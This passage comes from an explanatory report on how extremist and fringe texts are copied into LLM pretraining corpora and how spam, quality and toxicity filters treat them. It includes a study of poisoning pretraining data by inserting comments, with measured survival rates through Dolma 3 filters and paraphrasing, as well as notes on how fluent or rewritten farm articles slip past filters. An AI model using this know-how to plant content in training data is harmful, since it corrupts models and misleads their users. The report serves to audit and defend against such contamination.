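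The 16 texts therefore give almost no information about which of these corpora Dolma resembles. Their different domains don't help, since reposts of one text usually appear on different domains too. Dolma's builders had also removed repeat captures and identical documents before anyone drew the sample, so most of the evidence of copying was gone.

### How to count the copies

A sample can still supply the texts to look up. For each document confirmed as extremist, an auditor would search the whole corpus for other documents with the same or nearly the same wording and record the number of copies, *c*, including the original. A random sample picks up heavily copied texts more often, in proportion to their copies, so the number of different texts in the corpus is approximately

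$$25{,}000\times\sum_i\frac{1}{c_i}$$

where *i* runs over the extremist documents in the sample. Suppose that of 100 such documents, 50 turn out to be unique and 50 turn out to have 1,000 copies each. The first 50 would represent 1.25 million different texts and the other 50 only 1,250, although each group would fill the same number of documents.

The auditor would need to search both the collected pages before deduplication and the finished corpus. The first count would reflect how widely sites had copied a text and how often the crawler had returned to it. Recording domains and snapshots separately would help tell these reposts from repeat captures. The second count would show how many copies remained for a model to train on.

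Some corpus builders already keep records of this kind, mainly to decide which documents to repeat in training. *xGen-small Technical Report* describes saving the number of snapshots and the number of domains in which each document appears. *FineWeb2* (2025), a companion to FineWeb for languages other than English, stores the original size of each duplicate cluster with the document it keeps. An auditor who found an extremist page in French or Arabic could use that size to see how many copies the builders had found, but not to tell reposts from repeat captures.

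A university can also search a whole corpus. Elazar and colleagues built an index that finds and counts the documents containing a given phrase. For *CMASS*, a set of tests for AI search agents, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) indexed all 553 million documents of ClimbMix, a pretraining corpus from NVIDIA. The index is 559 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. They also grouped exact and near-duplicate documents without deleting any.

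Nikolaev and Mattheis print the texts that Mattheis read, so another team could search for distinctive sentences from them. One text is a column that promotes a book about South Africa after apartheid and sends readers to another site, VDARE, for the preface. A search could show whether other sites ran the same column. But ClimbMix is a filtered corpus, so a search there would count only the copies that survived filtering. A search for exact sentences would also miss paraphrases and pick up news articles that quote the text, which someone would have to remove by hand.

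### Which texts have the most copies

Elazar and colleagues counted duplicates across entire corpora, but for all text rather than extremist text specifically. They matched whole documents by hash, so their clusters contain only exact duplicates.

| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Share of corpus | Duplicate clusters | Average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 459.5 million | 49% | 218.9 million | 2.1 |
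| OSCAR | 164.7 million | 38% | 19.9 million | 8.3 |
| The Pile | 138.7 million | 66% | 64.6 million | 2.1 |
| C4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

The Pile's high share is deliberate, because its builders repeated sources they considered good. C4's builders had removed exact copies.

The averages limit how common mass copying can be. Every cluster contains at least two documents, and RedPajama's clusters contain only about 22 million documents beyond that minimum. Even if all of these were in clusters of exactly 1,000, there could be only about 22,000 such clusters, or 1 in 10,000 of all clusters. The same calculation allows about 125,000 in OSCAR, which comes entirely from Common Crawl. These limits apply only to exact copies.

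The most frequent texts are boilerplate. OSCAR's top entry, with 1.79 million copies, is a notice that visitors must register before they can log in. The next four are a request to enable JavaScript, a cookie notice, another JavaScript message and an explanation of forum registration. RedPajama's most frequent texts are nearly empty entries from a database of species names, and the top entry has 213,922 copies.

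In C4, which has no exact copies, Elazar and colleagues found groups of near-duplicate pages generated from templates, including pages for looking up the owner of a phone number. They also found many pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. Templates remain even after builders remove near-duplicate documents from a whole corpus. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined the lines and sentences that still repeated in such a corpus. The longer ones were mostly complete page templates, fixed disclaimers and large copied passages.

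Extremist texts could be copied many times and still not appear in Elazar and colleagues' lists, which give only the five most frequent texts in each corpus. The fifth text in OSCAR has 673,136 copies, so a manifesto with 1,000 copies would fall far short of that list.

### Repeat captures of state media

The most complete count of repeated political text covers state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a database of state-owned and state-funded news outlets to extract every page from the outlets' own domains in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Dropping countries and languages with few pages left 118 million articles. Because their definition of state media includes the BBC, they separate outlets whose editorial line the government controls from editorially independent ones.

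In English, state media of both kinds make up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the pages in each snapshot. The share is far higher in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8 percent), Turkmen (8.3 percent) and Belarusian (7.8 percent). Government-controlled outlets supply 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state media pages, and the rest have no label. FineWeb2 contains only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so the 17.8 percent share amounts to roughly 30,000 articles. Chinese has many more state media pages, but they make up 0.2 percent of the Chinese text.

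An outlet can also gain share without anyone copying it. Among English state media pages, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of that rise to independent publishers starting to block crawlers, which cut their page count several-fold while the controlled outlets' count changed much less. Part of the increase comes from the database reclassifying the main US government broadcaster as controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the proportion rises from 33 to 82 percent.

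Li and colleagues found that the 79 million English articles in their collection come from only 21 million web addresses, an average of 3.8 captures each. In the other languages, 39 million articles come from 37 million addresses. English has more repeats because the builders of FineWeb, the English dataset, removed duplicates within each snapshot, while the builders of FineWeb2, the multilingual one, removed them across all snapshots. When Li and colleagues compared 3,000 articles that shared an address with another capture, 59 percent were identical and the others differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

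A typical English state media article thus appears about four times in FineWeb, not counting reposts on other sites. An extremist essay on a small site might be captured less often, because the crawler prioritizes heavily linked sites. Li and colleagues searched only the outlets' own domains, so their count leaves out copies on mirrors and aggregators. Finding those copies requires matching the wording of the articles, as other researchers have done with news written by the Chinese state.

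## What search engine research shows about detecting spam pages

A corpus builder could try to remove the sites that copy a text instead of counting the copies. Search engines have long had a similar problem with web spam, meaning pages made to mislead search engines rather than serve readers. Spam gets into text corpora too. Kilgarriff and Suchomel, who compile web corpora, report in *Web spam* that it was the biggest difference between their 2008 corpus and one they crawled the same way in 2012.

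Researchers look for signs of spam in a page's text, its overlap with other pages, and the links between sites. The main studies date from 2004 to 2012. Their methods are still useful to understand, but they measured the amount of spam on a web without AI-written articles.

### Features of the text

For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) read 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and judged 13.8 percent to be spam. The crawler already avoided some known spam, so the true share was probably higher. They then tested which measurable features distinguished the spam pages from the rest.

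Many spammers stuffed pages with popular search terms to match more searches. Longer pages were therefore more often spam, but at almost every length most pages were legitimate. Title length was a better indicator of spam. Most pages with at least 24 words in the title were spam, though such pages made up only 1.2 percent of the crawl. Some spammers also ran words together, as in "freepictures", to catch searches typed without spaces. Half of the pages whose words averaged eight letters were spam, as was every sampled page whose words averaged ten.

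The share of a page's words that sit inside links was only a weak sign of spam. The share of the whole file that is visible text was more useful. Most web pages consist largely of code for layout and menus, but a spammer writing for a search engine has little reason to design an attractive page, so visible text tends to make up more of the file.

Compression exposes repetition because a program such as gzip stores the second occurrence of a passage as a short reference to the first. A page that repeats its keywords therefore shrinks more than ordinary prose does. The average page in the crawl shrank to about half its size. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter or less, 70 percent were spam. Compression ratio was the best single feature, but on its own it found only 27.9 percent of the spam. It also measures repetition only within a page, so it does not show whether an essay has been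 copied across many sites.

Ntoulas and colleagues also found that pages were more often spam when an unusually small share of their words came from the 200 most common, probably because some spammers drew words at random from a dictionary. A spammer could defeat this test by repeating "the", so the researchers also measured how many of the 500 most common words appeared on a page at all. Spam was far more common among the few pages that contained at least three quarters of them.

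The most elaborate features used sequences of several words. For a page with *k* overlapping sequences *g<sub>1</sub>*, …, *g<sub>k</sub>*, one score was

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(g_i)$$

where *P(g<sub>i</sub>)* is the frequency of the sequence in the whole crawl. Random words produce rare sequences and a high score, while repetitive spam can produce a very low one. Spam was more common at both extremes.

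A decision tree combined these features with some others. It checks each page against a series of conditions, such as whether a score exceeds some threshold, and the training algorithm picks the conditions that best separate spam from other pages. Ntoulas and colleagues trained the tree on nine tenths of the labeled pages, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every page had been tested. They also tried two ways of combining ten trees. In bagging, each tree trains on a different random sample and the majority decides. In boosting, each new tree gives more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong.

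| Classifier | Recall (share of spam found) | Precision (share of flags that were correct) | Pages misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.1% | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| Bagging | 84.4% | 91.2% | 3.3% |
| Boosting | 86.2% | 91.1% | 3.1% |

These are good results for such simple measurements, but most of the features detect text that no person would write for a reader. A content farm's copy of a news article or a fluent conspiracy essay has the same ordinary words in the same ordinary order as the original. Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, and pointed out that adding common words to nonsense would fool one of their tests.

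### A classifier that learns from raw bytes

A classifier can also learn its own features. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke built one after disappointing results with ClueWeb09, a 2009 research crawl of a billion pages, and described it in *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets* (2011). In their test searches of the crawl's 504 million English pages, 81 percent of the top-ten results they examined were spam or junk.

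Their classifier treats a page, including its code, as a string of bytes and records which sequences of four bytes occur in it. The phrase "free mp3", for example, contains "free", "ree " and "ee m". Each sequence *j* has a weight *β<sub>j</sub>*, and the page's score *s* is the sum of the weights of the sequences it contains. During training, each labeled page changes the weights of its own sequences:

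$$\beta_j\leftarrow\beta_j+0.002\left(y-\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\right)$$

Here *y* is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the classifier's current estimate of the probability that the page is spam. Sequences on spam pages gain weight, and they gain the most when that estimate is far too low.

Cormack and colleagues trained the classifier separately on three sets of examples:

- **UK2006:** 767 spam and 7,474 other pages from an older crawl of British sites.
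- **Britney:** the top ten results for 1,000 popular searches, all labeled spam without anyone reading them, and 10,000 pages listed in the Open Directory, a web directory, labeled as legitimate. "Britney spears" was the most popular search.
- **Group X:** 756 search results that the researchers labeled by hand in under two and a half hours.

They then averaged the three scores. On other hand-labeled pages from the full English crawl, the combined score had an area under the curve of 0.95, so it would rank a random spam page as spammier than a random legitimate page about 95 percent of the time.

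The published scores are percentiles. A page with a score of 20 is less spammy than 20 percent of the English crawl, so lower scores mean spammier pages. On the download page, *Waterloo Spam Rankings for the ClueWeb09 Dataset*, Cormack suggests treating every page that scores below 70 as spam, which would discard 70 percent of the crawl.

Cormack and colleagues applied the spam scores to results that research groups had submitted to TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods. Filtering with a cutoff of 70 raised the estimated share of relevant pages in one simple method's top ten results from 8 to 44 percent. That method had been the worst of the 37 submissions that used the larger collection, but with filtering it beat the best unfiltered submission, which scored 41 percent. Moving spammy pages down the rankings instead of deleting them raised the average share of relevant pages in the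 top 30 from 26 to 39 percent.

Those gains do not show that the classifier detects only spam. Cormack and colleagues counted low-quality junk as spam because they often could not tell the two apart. They doubted that the classifier had learned some other aspect of quality, but argued that a search engine would benefit either way. The difference matters more to a corpus builder, because a classifier that penalizes amateur web design might remove harmless personal sites and keep a professionally produced propaganda outlet.

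The scores were also less useful on another crawl. In *Revisiting Spam Filtering in Web Search*, Gallagher, Mackenzie and Culpepper used them to filter results from 50-million-page subsets of ClueWeb09 and its 2012 successor. With the cutoff at 70, ranking quality for the better of their two search methods, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.25 on the 2009 pages. On the 2012 pages, it fell from 0.47 to 0.41 with one set of searches and from 0.23 to 0.17 with another.

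Gallagher and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the subsets were made. The 2009 subset holds the first English pages the crawler fetched, including much of Wikipedia, while the 2012 subset takes every fourteenth page of the crawl. A cutoff that works well on one crawl can therefore remove many useful pages from another.

### Overlap with other pages

Comparing pages can reveal copied text that looks normal on any single page. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork started from a German spam operation they had discovered by chance. Their 2002 crawl contained more than a million of its addresses, on 116,654 host names that all led to a single machine. The operation's software built each page from randomly chosen, grammatical German sentences, so the short preview in search results did not show that the page was nonsense.

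To find similar sites, Fetterly and colleagues took these steps:

1. They grouped near-duplicate pages and kept one from each group.
2. They divided every remaining page into overlapping five-word phrases and kept a sample of 84, using a relative of MinHash, a method that corpus builders now use to find near-duplicates.
3. They called a phrase popular if it turned up in the samples of at least five pages.
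4. For selected pages with many popular phrases, they looked for a small "covering set" of other pages that together contained all of those phrases. They repeatedly added the page that supplied the most phrases still missing.
5. They averaged the number of popular phrases per page across each site, to find sites that relied heavily on repeated text.

Most pages on the German site shared between 50 and 80 of their 84 sampled phrases with other pages. The method also found a satellite television spam site and a site that had copied much of its text from the Open Directory. However, among sites whose pages shared many phrases on average, the second largest by page count was a weather service, whose forecasts naturally reuse a few phrases. Fetterly and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell legitimate reuse from spam.

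They also estimate that about a third of web pages contained more replicated than original content, even with near-duplicates removed. "Replicated" is a broad term here, since the most common phrase in their 2004 crawl was "4 5 6 7 8", and many other common phrases came from menus, copyright notices and forum software.

The sampling missed some copied phrases, so Najork (2012) developed an exhaustive method in *Detecting Quilted Web Pages at Scale*. A quilted page is one stitched together from parts of other pages. Let *G(d)* be the set of five-word phrases on page *d*, and let *n(g)* be the number of pages that contain phrase *g*. The share of the page that could be patches from elsewhere is

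$$f(d)=\frac{|\{g\in G(d):1<n(g)\le 50\}|}{|G(d)|}$$

In Najork's main setting, a page counts as quilted if *f(d)* is at least one half and it takes at least four other pages to supply the patches. The upper limit of 50 excludes common expressions and boilerplate.

Najork found 58.0 million quilted pages among the 504 million English pages of ClueWeb09. He judged 27 of a random 100 to be spam. Many of the others were blog home pages, which repeat the text of the blog's own posts. When he required the source pages to be on other domains, the total fell to 20.6 million and the spam count in a new sample rose to 34 of 100. A third version, which required the servers to have different internet addresses, gave 26 of 100. The samples are so small that all three results are compatible with the same underlying spam rate, although Najork treats the rise to 34 as evidence that his refinement helped.

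The legitimate pages included copies of song lyrics, technical standards and government notices. The spam included sites that had copied a coherent passage, such as a short essay, to attract visitors to an unrelated business. This resembles a content farm reposting a fringe essay, and it shows that overlap can expose copied text even when it reads well.

The method can still miss simple reposts. A page that consists of one copied article needs only one source, so it does not meet the four-source requirement unless its menus and other surrounding text match further pages. If an essay appears word for word on more than 50 pages, all of its phrases exceed the limit and the formula excludes them, so the method is weakest on the most widely copied texts. Fetterly and colleagues also set whole-page copies aside at the start because they wanted to study smaller fragments. Finding complete reposts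 requires near-duplicate detection.

### Links from trusted sites

Links provide evidence that does not depend on the wording of a page at all. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), relies on the observation that people who run good sites seldom link to spam. A person checks a small set of seed sites, and trust then spreads from these along links:

$$t=0.85\,T\,t+0.15\,d$$

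The list *t* holds every site's trust score. The list *d* divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds and gives every other site zero. *T* splits each site's trust equally among the sites it links to. A seed with ten outgoing links passes 8.5 percent of its trust to each, and the amount shrinks again at every step. PageRank uses almost the same formula, but its *d* gives every site, including spam sites, an equal starting share.

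Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They wanted seed sites whose links led to many others, but the top candidates included many spam sites that had copied the entire Open Directory, links included. After removing candidates that no major directory listed, they examined 1,250 by hand and accepted 178, each belonging to an identifiable authority such as a university, government body or company.

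"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" ranked sites by PageRank and by TrustRank, divided each ranking into 20 groups, and checked a sample from each group for spam. The samples from the five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, while almost 20 percent of the usable sample from the second-highest PageRank group was spam.

Spammers try to raise their scores with link farms, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) analyze in *Link Spam Alliances*. Their model has one target page that the spammer wants to promote, *k* boosting pages that the spammer also controls, and "hijacked" links from outside, such as those posted on an unmoderated message board. The best arrangement is for every boosting page to link only to the target and for the target to link back to them. Without hijacked links, the target's PageRank is then

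$$\frac{ck+1}{(1+c)N}$$

where *N* is the number of pages on the web and *c* is usually 0.85. With 1,000 boosting pages, this comes to about 460/*N*. If two such farms link their targets to each other and drop the links back to the boosting pages, each target rises to 851/*N*. Both spammers gain without any outside site having linked to them.

TrustRank blocks this strategy because boosting pages start with no trust to pass on. A farm has to get trust from outside. It can hijack links, take over an abandoned domain that other sites still link to, or build a "honey pot", which is a set of useful pages, such as copied software manuals, that also contains hidden links to spam.

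A link farm can retain trust that reaches it. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's model, a target page that links back to its boosting pages ends up with 1/(1 − *c*²), or about 3.6, times the trust it would have had without those links.

Common Crawl's harmonic centrality uses no trusted seeds, but small farms have little effect on it. A thousand farm domains that link to a target add at most 1,000 to its score, whereas one hijacked link on a popular site could add millions by shortening the path to the target from every domain that leads to the popular site.

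### What carries over to training data

Gyöngyi and colleagues define web spam by the intention to mislead search engines. Under that definition, a corpus passed through a perfect spam filter would still contain an openly extremist blog that publishes essays for its followers. The filter would remove a page stuffed with camera names, even though a model would learn nothing dangerous from it. Cormack and colleagues used a broader definition that might catch some extremist pages as junk, but neither they nor the other teams tested their methods on extremist text.

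A filter that removes copying sites could still reduce a fringe text's exposure count, depending partly on what the filter analyzes. Ntoulas and colleagues' wording features would score an essay much the same on every site. Cormack and colleagues' classifier also uses the surrounding code and menus, so it might reject the essay on a link farm and accept it on a tidy blog. Trust scores depend entirely on the site, so a filter based on them could remove reposts on obscure domains while keeping a copy on a large platform that many reputable sites link to.

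Search engines can also tolerate errors that matter more in a training corpus. More than a third of the AltaVista sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave almost all of them a score of zero, whether they were honest or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable because such sites rank low in search results anyway. Training does not weight pages by search rank, however, so a page that no searcher would reach can count as much as one from a famous newspaper. Removing every site with a score of zero would also discard many small, legitimate sites, a serious loss because poorly linked domains supply most of the usable text in Common Crawl.

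Rewriting copied text weakens overlap as evidence of copying. Spammers rephrased copied articles well before ChatGPT, a practice Farooq (2019) calls "article spinning" in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. Older spinning software often left awkward sentences that word-sequence statistics might catch, but a language model's fluent paraphrase may escape both those statistics and the overlap tests.

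Evidence about whole sites should be more reliable, because rewriting the articles does not hide the shared advertising accounts and paid links that helped Manach and the DeGenTWeb team connect groups of farms.

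## Which pages pass the quality filters for training data

The filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus that trained the Olmo 3 models, evaluate each page separately. Nearly all of them measure how a page is written and laid out, and none checks for shared advertising accounts or paid links. They remove a lot of spam, but a fringe article in fluent English can pass all of them.

### Rules about a page's address and form

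*Olmo 3* reports the share of the original pages that each early filter removed. The filters ran in sequence, so a page that several of them would have removed counts only toward the first of those filters.

| Filter | What it looks for | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short or very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
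| Repetition | Text that repeats within the page | 12.5% |
| Lines | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases | 2.8% |
| Language | Pages that are probably not in English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Many capitalized words or known junk patterns | 3.7% |

The address filter catches pornographic sites and known spammers, but it misses a content farm with a harmless name, such as one that has taken over a nonprofit's abandoned domain.

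Some developers also remove sites whose owners object to AI training. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model from Switzerland, developers checked the largest domains for robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed its pages from every snapshot back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The rule applies by domain, so a content farm's copies of newspaper articles can stay in the data if the newspaper opts out but the farm does not.

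The length rule should remove the empty shell pages that DFRLab found on the Glassbridge sites. The repetition rule catches keyword stuffing but, like the compression test for search engines, misses copies on other sites. The sentence rules drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of its sentences look like junk. A conspiracy post in capital letters would probably fail, but a sober essay making the same claims would pass.

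*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact limits of similar rules used for a model of 34 European languages. The rules drop a page if it has fewer than 50 words, if digits exceed 11 percent of its characters, or if capital letters exceed 23 percent. At least 8 percent of the words must be stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Ordinary prose stays well within these limits regardless of its viewpoint.

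The language filter in Dolma 3 keeps a page if a small classifier estimates a probability above 65 percent that the page is in English. The filter removed few pages, probably because most foreign-language pages had already failed another rule. A Russian article that this filter would remove can pass once a content farm translates it into English.

### The quality classifier

Pages that pass these rules receive a quality score from a classifier, which the Olmo 3 team trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, from real conversations with ChatGPT, and from two collections of mostly machine-written instructions and dialogues. The classifier gives a page a high score when its wording resembles a helpful explanation or a chatbot's answer, without checking whether the content is true.

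Three of those four collections contain chatbot text, so an AI-written farm article might score well simply because it sounds like a chatbot. This is an inference from the training examples, and confirming it would require a test on known farm articles.

The team sorted pages into 24 topics and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring 40 percent within each. A political essay therefore only had to score above the bottom 40 percent or so of political pages to be kept. Pages in the top 5 percent of a topic could appear up to seven times in the training mix, so a fringe article in that tier could be repeated that often even if only one record of it survived. But the mix favors science and software over most other topics, which leaves less room for political pages of any kind.

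In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested whether quality filters also remove harmful text. They examined sentences that mention a known person in pages from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They then built two quality classifiers of an older design, one favoring text that resembles Wikipedia and the other favoring text that resembles pages popular on Reddit.

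| Classifier prefers text like | All sentences kept | Harmful sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 55% | 69.3% |

Sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful were more likely to survive quality filtering than sentences in general. Those tools make many mistakes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the results give no reason to expect a quality filter to also remove harmful text.

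### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores text for content such as insults, threats and hatred. The original *Dolma* used one, but the web filtering steps described in *Olmo 3* do not include one.

The Apertus team trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages, not including Russian or Arabic. The classifiers' training examples were labeled for bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence and abuse. In each language, the team removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's October release, says the team still applies these filters.

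Removing a fixed 5 percent of documents takes out mostly text that is neither extremist nor hateful. If about 1 document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, as Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma, such documents would make up only about 1 percent of what the filter removes, even with a perfect ranking. The Apertus team also exempted two English collections that another classifier had already selected for educational content. Those collections supplied all the general English web text in the first stage of training and most of it in the last two.

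Toxicity classifiers also differ in which text they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three on the same sentences. The classifier from the original Dolma flagged 2,649, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Google's Perspective API flagged 459. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

Toxicity classifiers have even more trouble with long, calm texts. When Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on their expert-labeled web pages, it detected 51 percent of the toxic ones, partly because the pages covered harms it was not built to detect, such as instructions for crime. A racist essay might get a high bias score even without a slur, but an essay claiming that NASA staged the Moon landings contains no toxic content for a classifier to detect.

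### How often inserted comments survive

No one appears to have measured how many content farm articles pass a modern pipeline's filters. The closest estimates, from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), are for comments on web pages. The researchers took archived copies of pages that already had comments, replaced the comments with short texts of their own, and ran the results through the Dolma 3 filters.

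About 72 percent of the inserted comments survived text extraction. The pages that contained them then passed the filters at these rates:

| Filter | Share that passed | Share left from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Length, symbol, repetition and similar rules | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 5.5% |

Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2 percent. Graf and colleagues do not consider that difference significant.

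These figures cannot be used to estimate how often farm articles pass the filters. The inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, and the filters evaluate the whole document, so the result depends mostly on the surrounding page. The 11.6 percent left after the language filter is fairly close to the 15 percent of all pages that survived the equivalent steps for Olmo 3. An article makes up most of its page, so a well-written one could pass at a much higher rate than 5.5 percent.

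The estimates are also of little use for judging the effect of copying. Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents, and it made no difference, probably because the surrounding pages all differed. That step would be much more likely to remove a repost of a whole article. The estimates come from a single pipeline, and Graf and colleagues warn that others may give different results.

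### What happens when builders rewrite pages

Some corpus builders use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, then train on the new version. The Olmo 3 team, for example, included rewritten text in a later stage of training.

Graf and colleagues tested what such rewriting preserves. They took pages that had passed all the filters, inserted different kinds of text, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. In 300 of these documents, the inserted text claimed that one thing, such as a company, was better than a similar one. The claim survived in 65.3 percent of them, as judged by another language model. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0 percent.

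A rewriting model is designed to change a passage's wording but keep its meaning, and most filters depend on wording. Paraphrasing can therefore remove the slurs, capital letters and clumsy sentences that would have led a filter to reject a page, while leaving its central claim in place. The new version may even score higher with a quality classifier that favors explanatory prose. A farm that paraphrases articles before publishing them should get a similar benefit, although Graf and colleagues tested only rewriting by the corpus builder.

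Their claims were also mild. A model asked to paraphrase a call for violence might refuse or tone it down, so the two-thirds figure may be too high for extremist text.

### Two filters aimed at harmful claims

Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of their model. They first removed domains on blacklists of propaganda sites, many of which are banned in the European Union. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text.

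They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, and discarded the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the documents.

Clustering can catch reposts on sites that are not blacklisted, because a repost contains the same words as the original and the two should usually land in the same cluster. But the method does not separate texts by which side they take. It removes an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda, and it can miss propaganda about the economy or vaccines. Bergmanis and colleagues applied it only to Russian, so only the blacklists and the ordinary rules would apply to a translation of the same article into another language. They report no error rate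 for the filter, so it is impossible to say how much of that 5 percent was propaganda.

Mendu and colleagues built a filter from the GPT-4o labels in their audit. Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be expensive, so they trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on roughly 250,000 of the labeled pages. The table gives its results for toxic pages, which promote harm rather than discuss it.

| Category | Precision (share of flags that were correct) | Recall (share of toxic pages found) |
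|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |

HarmFormer does worst on the two categories that matter most for fringe text. It misses more than half of the toxic pages about hate and violence, and two in five of its flags there are wrong. Most of its false alarms are news reports.

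Even these figures overstate HarmFormer's accuracy, because they measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o found only 57 percent of the pages that experts had labeled toxic for ideological harm. If HarmFormer finds 57 percent of the pages GPT-4o correctly flags, it would catch about a third of the pages the experts labeled toxic, plus any that GPT-4o missed and HarmFormer caught. HarmFormer also reads at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, so it can miss material late in a long essay. Its test set had a high proportion of harmful pages, so its precision would be lower on a random sample of the web.

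Copies of a text tend to pass or fail a filter together, so a filter with 57 percent recall is more likely to remove nearly all of a text's reposts, or almost none, than 57 of every 100.

### What filtering costs

The best-documented failure is the word list used to filter C4, a 2019 corpus. C4's builders deleted every page that contained any of several hundred "bad" words, using a list originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without that step and studied what the filter had removed.

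The list removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31 percent of the deleted pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled were largely sexual, and many of the others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed pages about same-sex relationships at a high rate. Using a statistical model of dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimate that it removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It would not have removed a racist essay that contained none of the listed words.

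Newer data shows the same kind of side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the same word list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the women whose mentions the tested filters removed, so part of the gap comes from the list removing pornography, as its makers intended.

Dropping the list does not necessarily harm a model's general ability. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that omits it and deletes bad lines instead of whole pages. This kept 16.4 percent more text than filtering by document, and a small model trained on the result scored highest on benchmarks among the four versions tested. However, the pipeline changed several rules at once, and the benchmarks did not measure harmful output.

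Thoroughly filtering a subject out of training data can greatly weaken what a model learns about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless test case and trained models of many sizes on text with the medical material removed. Filtering worked better as models grew. They report that the largest filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same medical ability as an unfiltered one. Removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. With fringe text, a builder could use token removal to cut a quoted manifesto from a news report and keep the rest. But an extremist essay on immigration would probably be harder to isolate than medical text, which has a distinctive vocabulary, because the essay uses many of the same words as ordinary journalism.

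A model that has seen little toxic text can also be harder to correct afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small Olmo model on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added increasing amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, before and after several treatments.

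| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A written instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The base model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but every treatment in the table left it less toxic than the model without that data. It also recognized toxic text better and represented toxicity more distinctly, which probably made toxicity easier to suppress. With steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, the benefit of adding 4chan data began to shrink past 10 percent.

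The result is a good argument against automatically removing all offensive text, but it does not justify leaving mass-copied fringe text in a corpus. A share of 10 percent is about 200 times the rate of extremist and hateful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma. In addition, the experiment measured abusive language, but a model can repeat a conspiracy theory without insulting anyone. Even if training on some hateful text helps models, the benefit could come from many different examples rather than a thousand copies of one.

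## How near-duplicate pages are found and which copies escape

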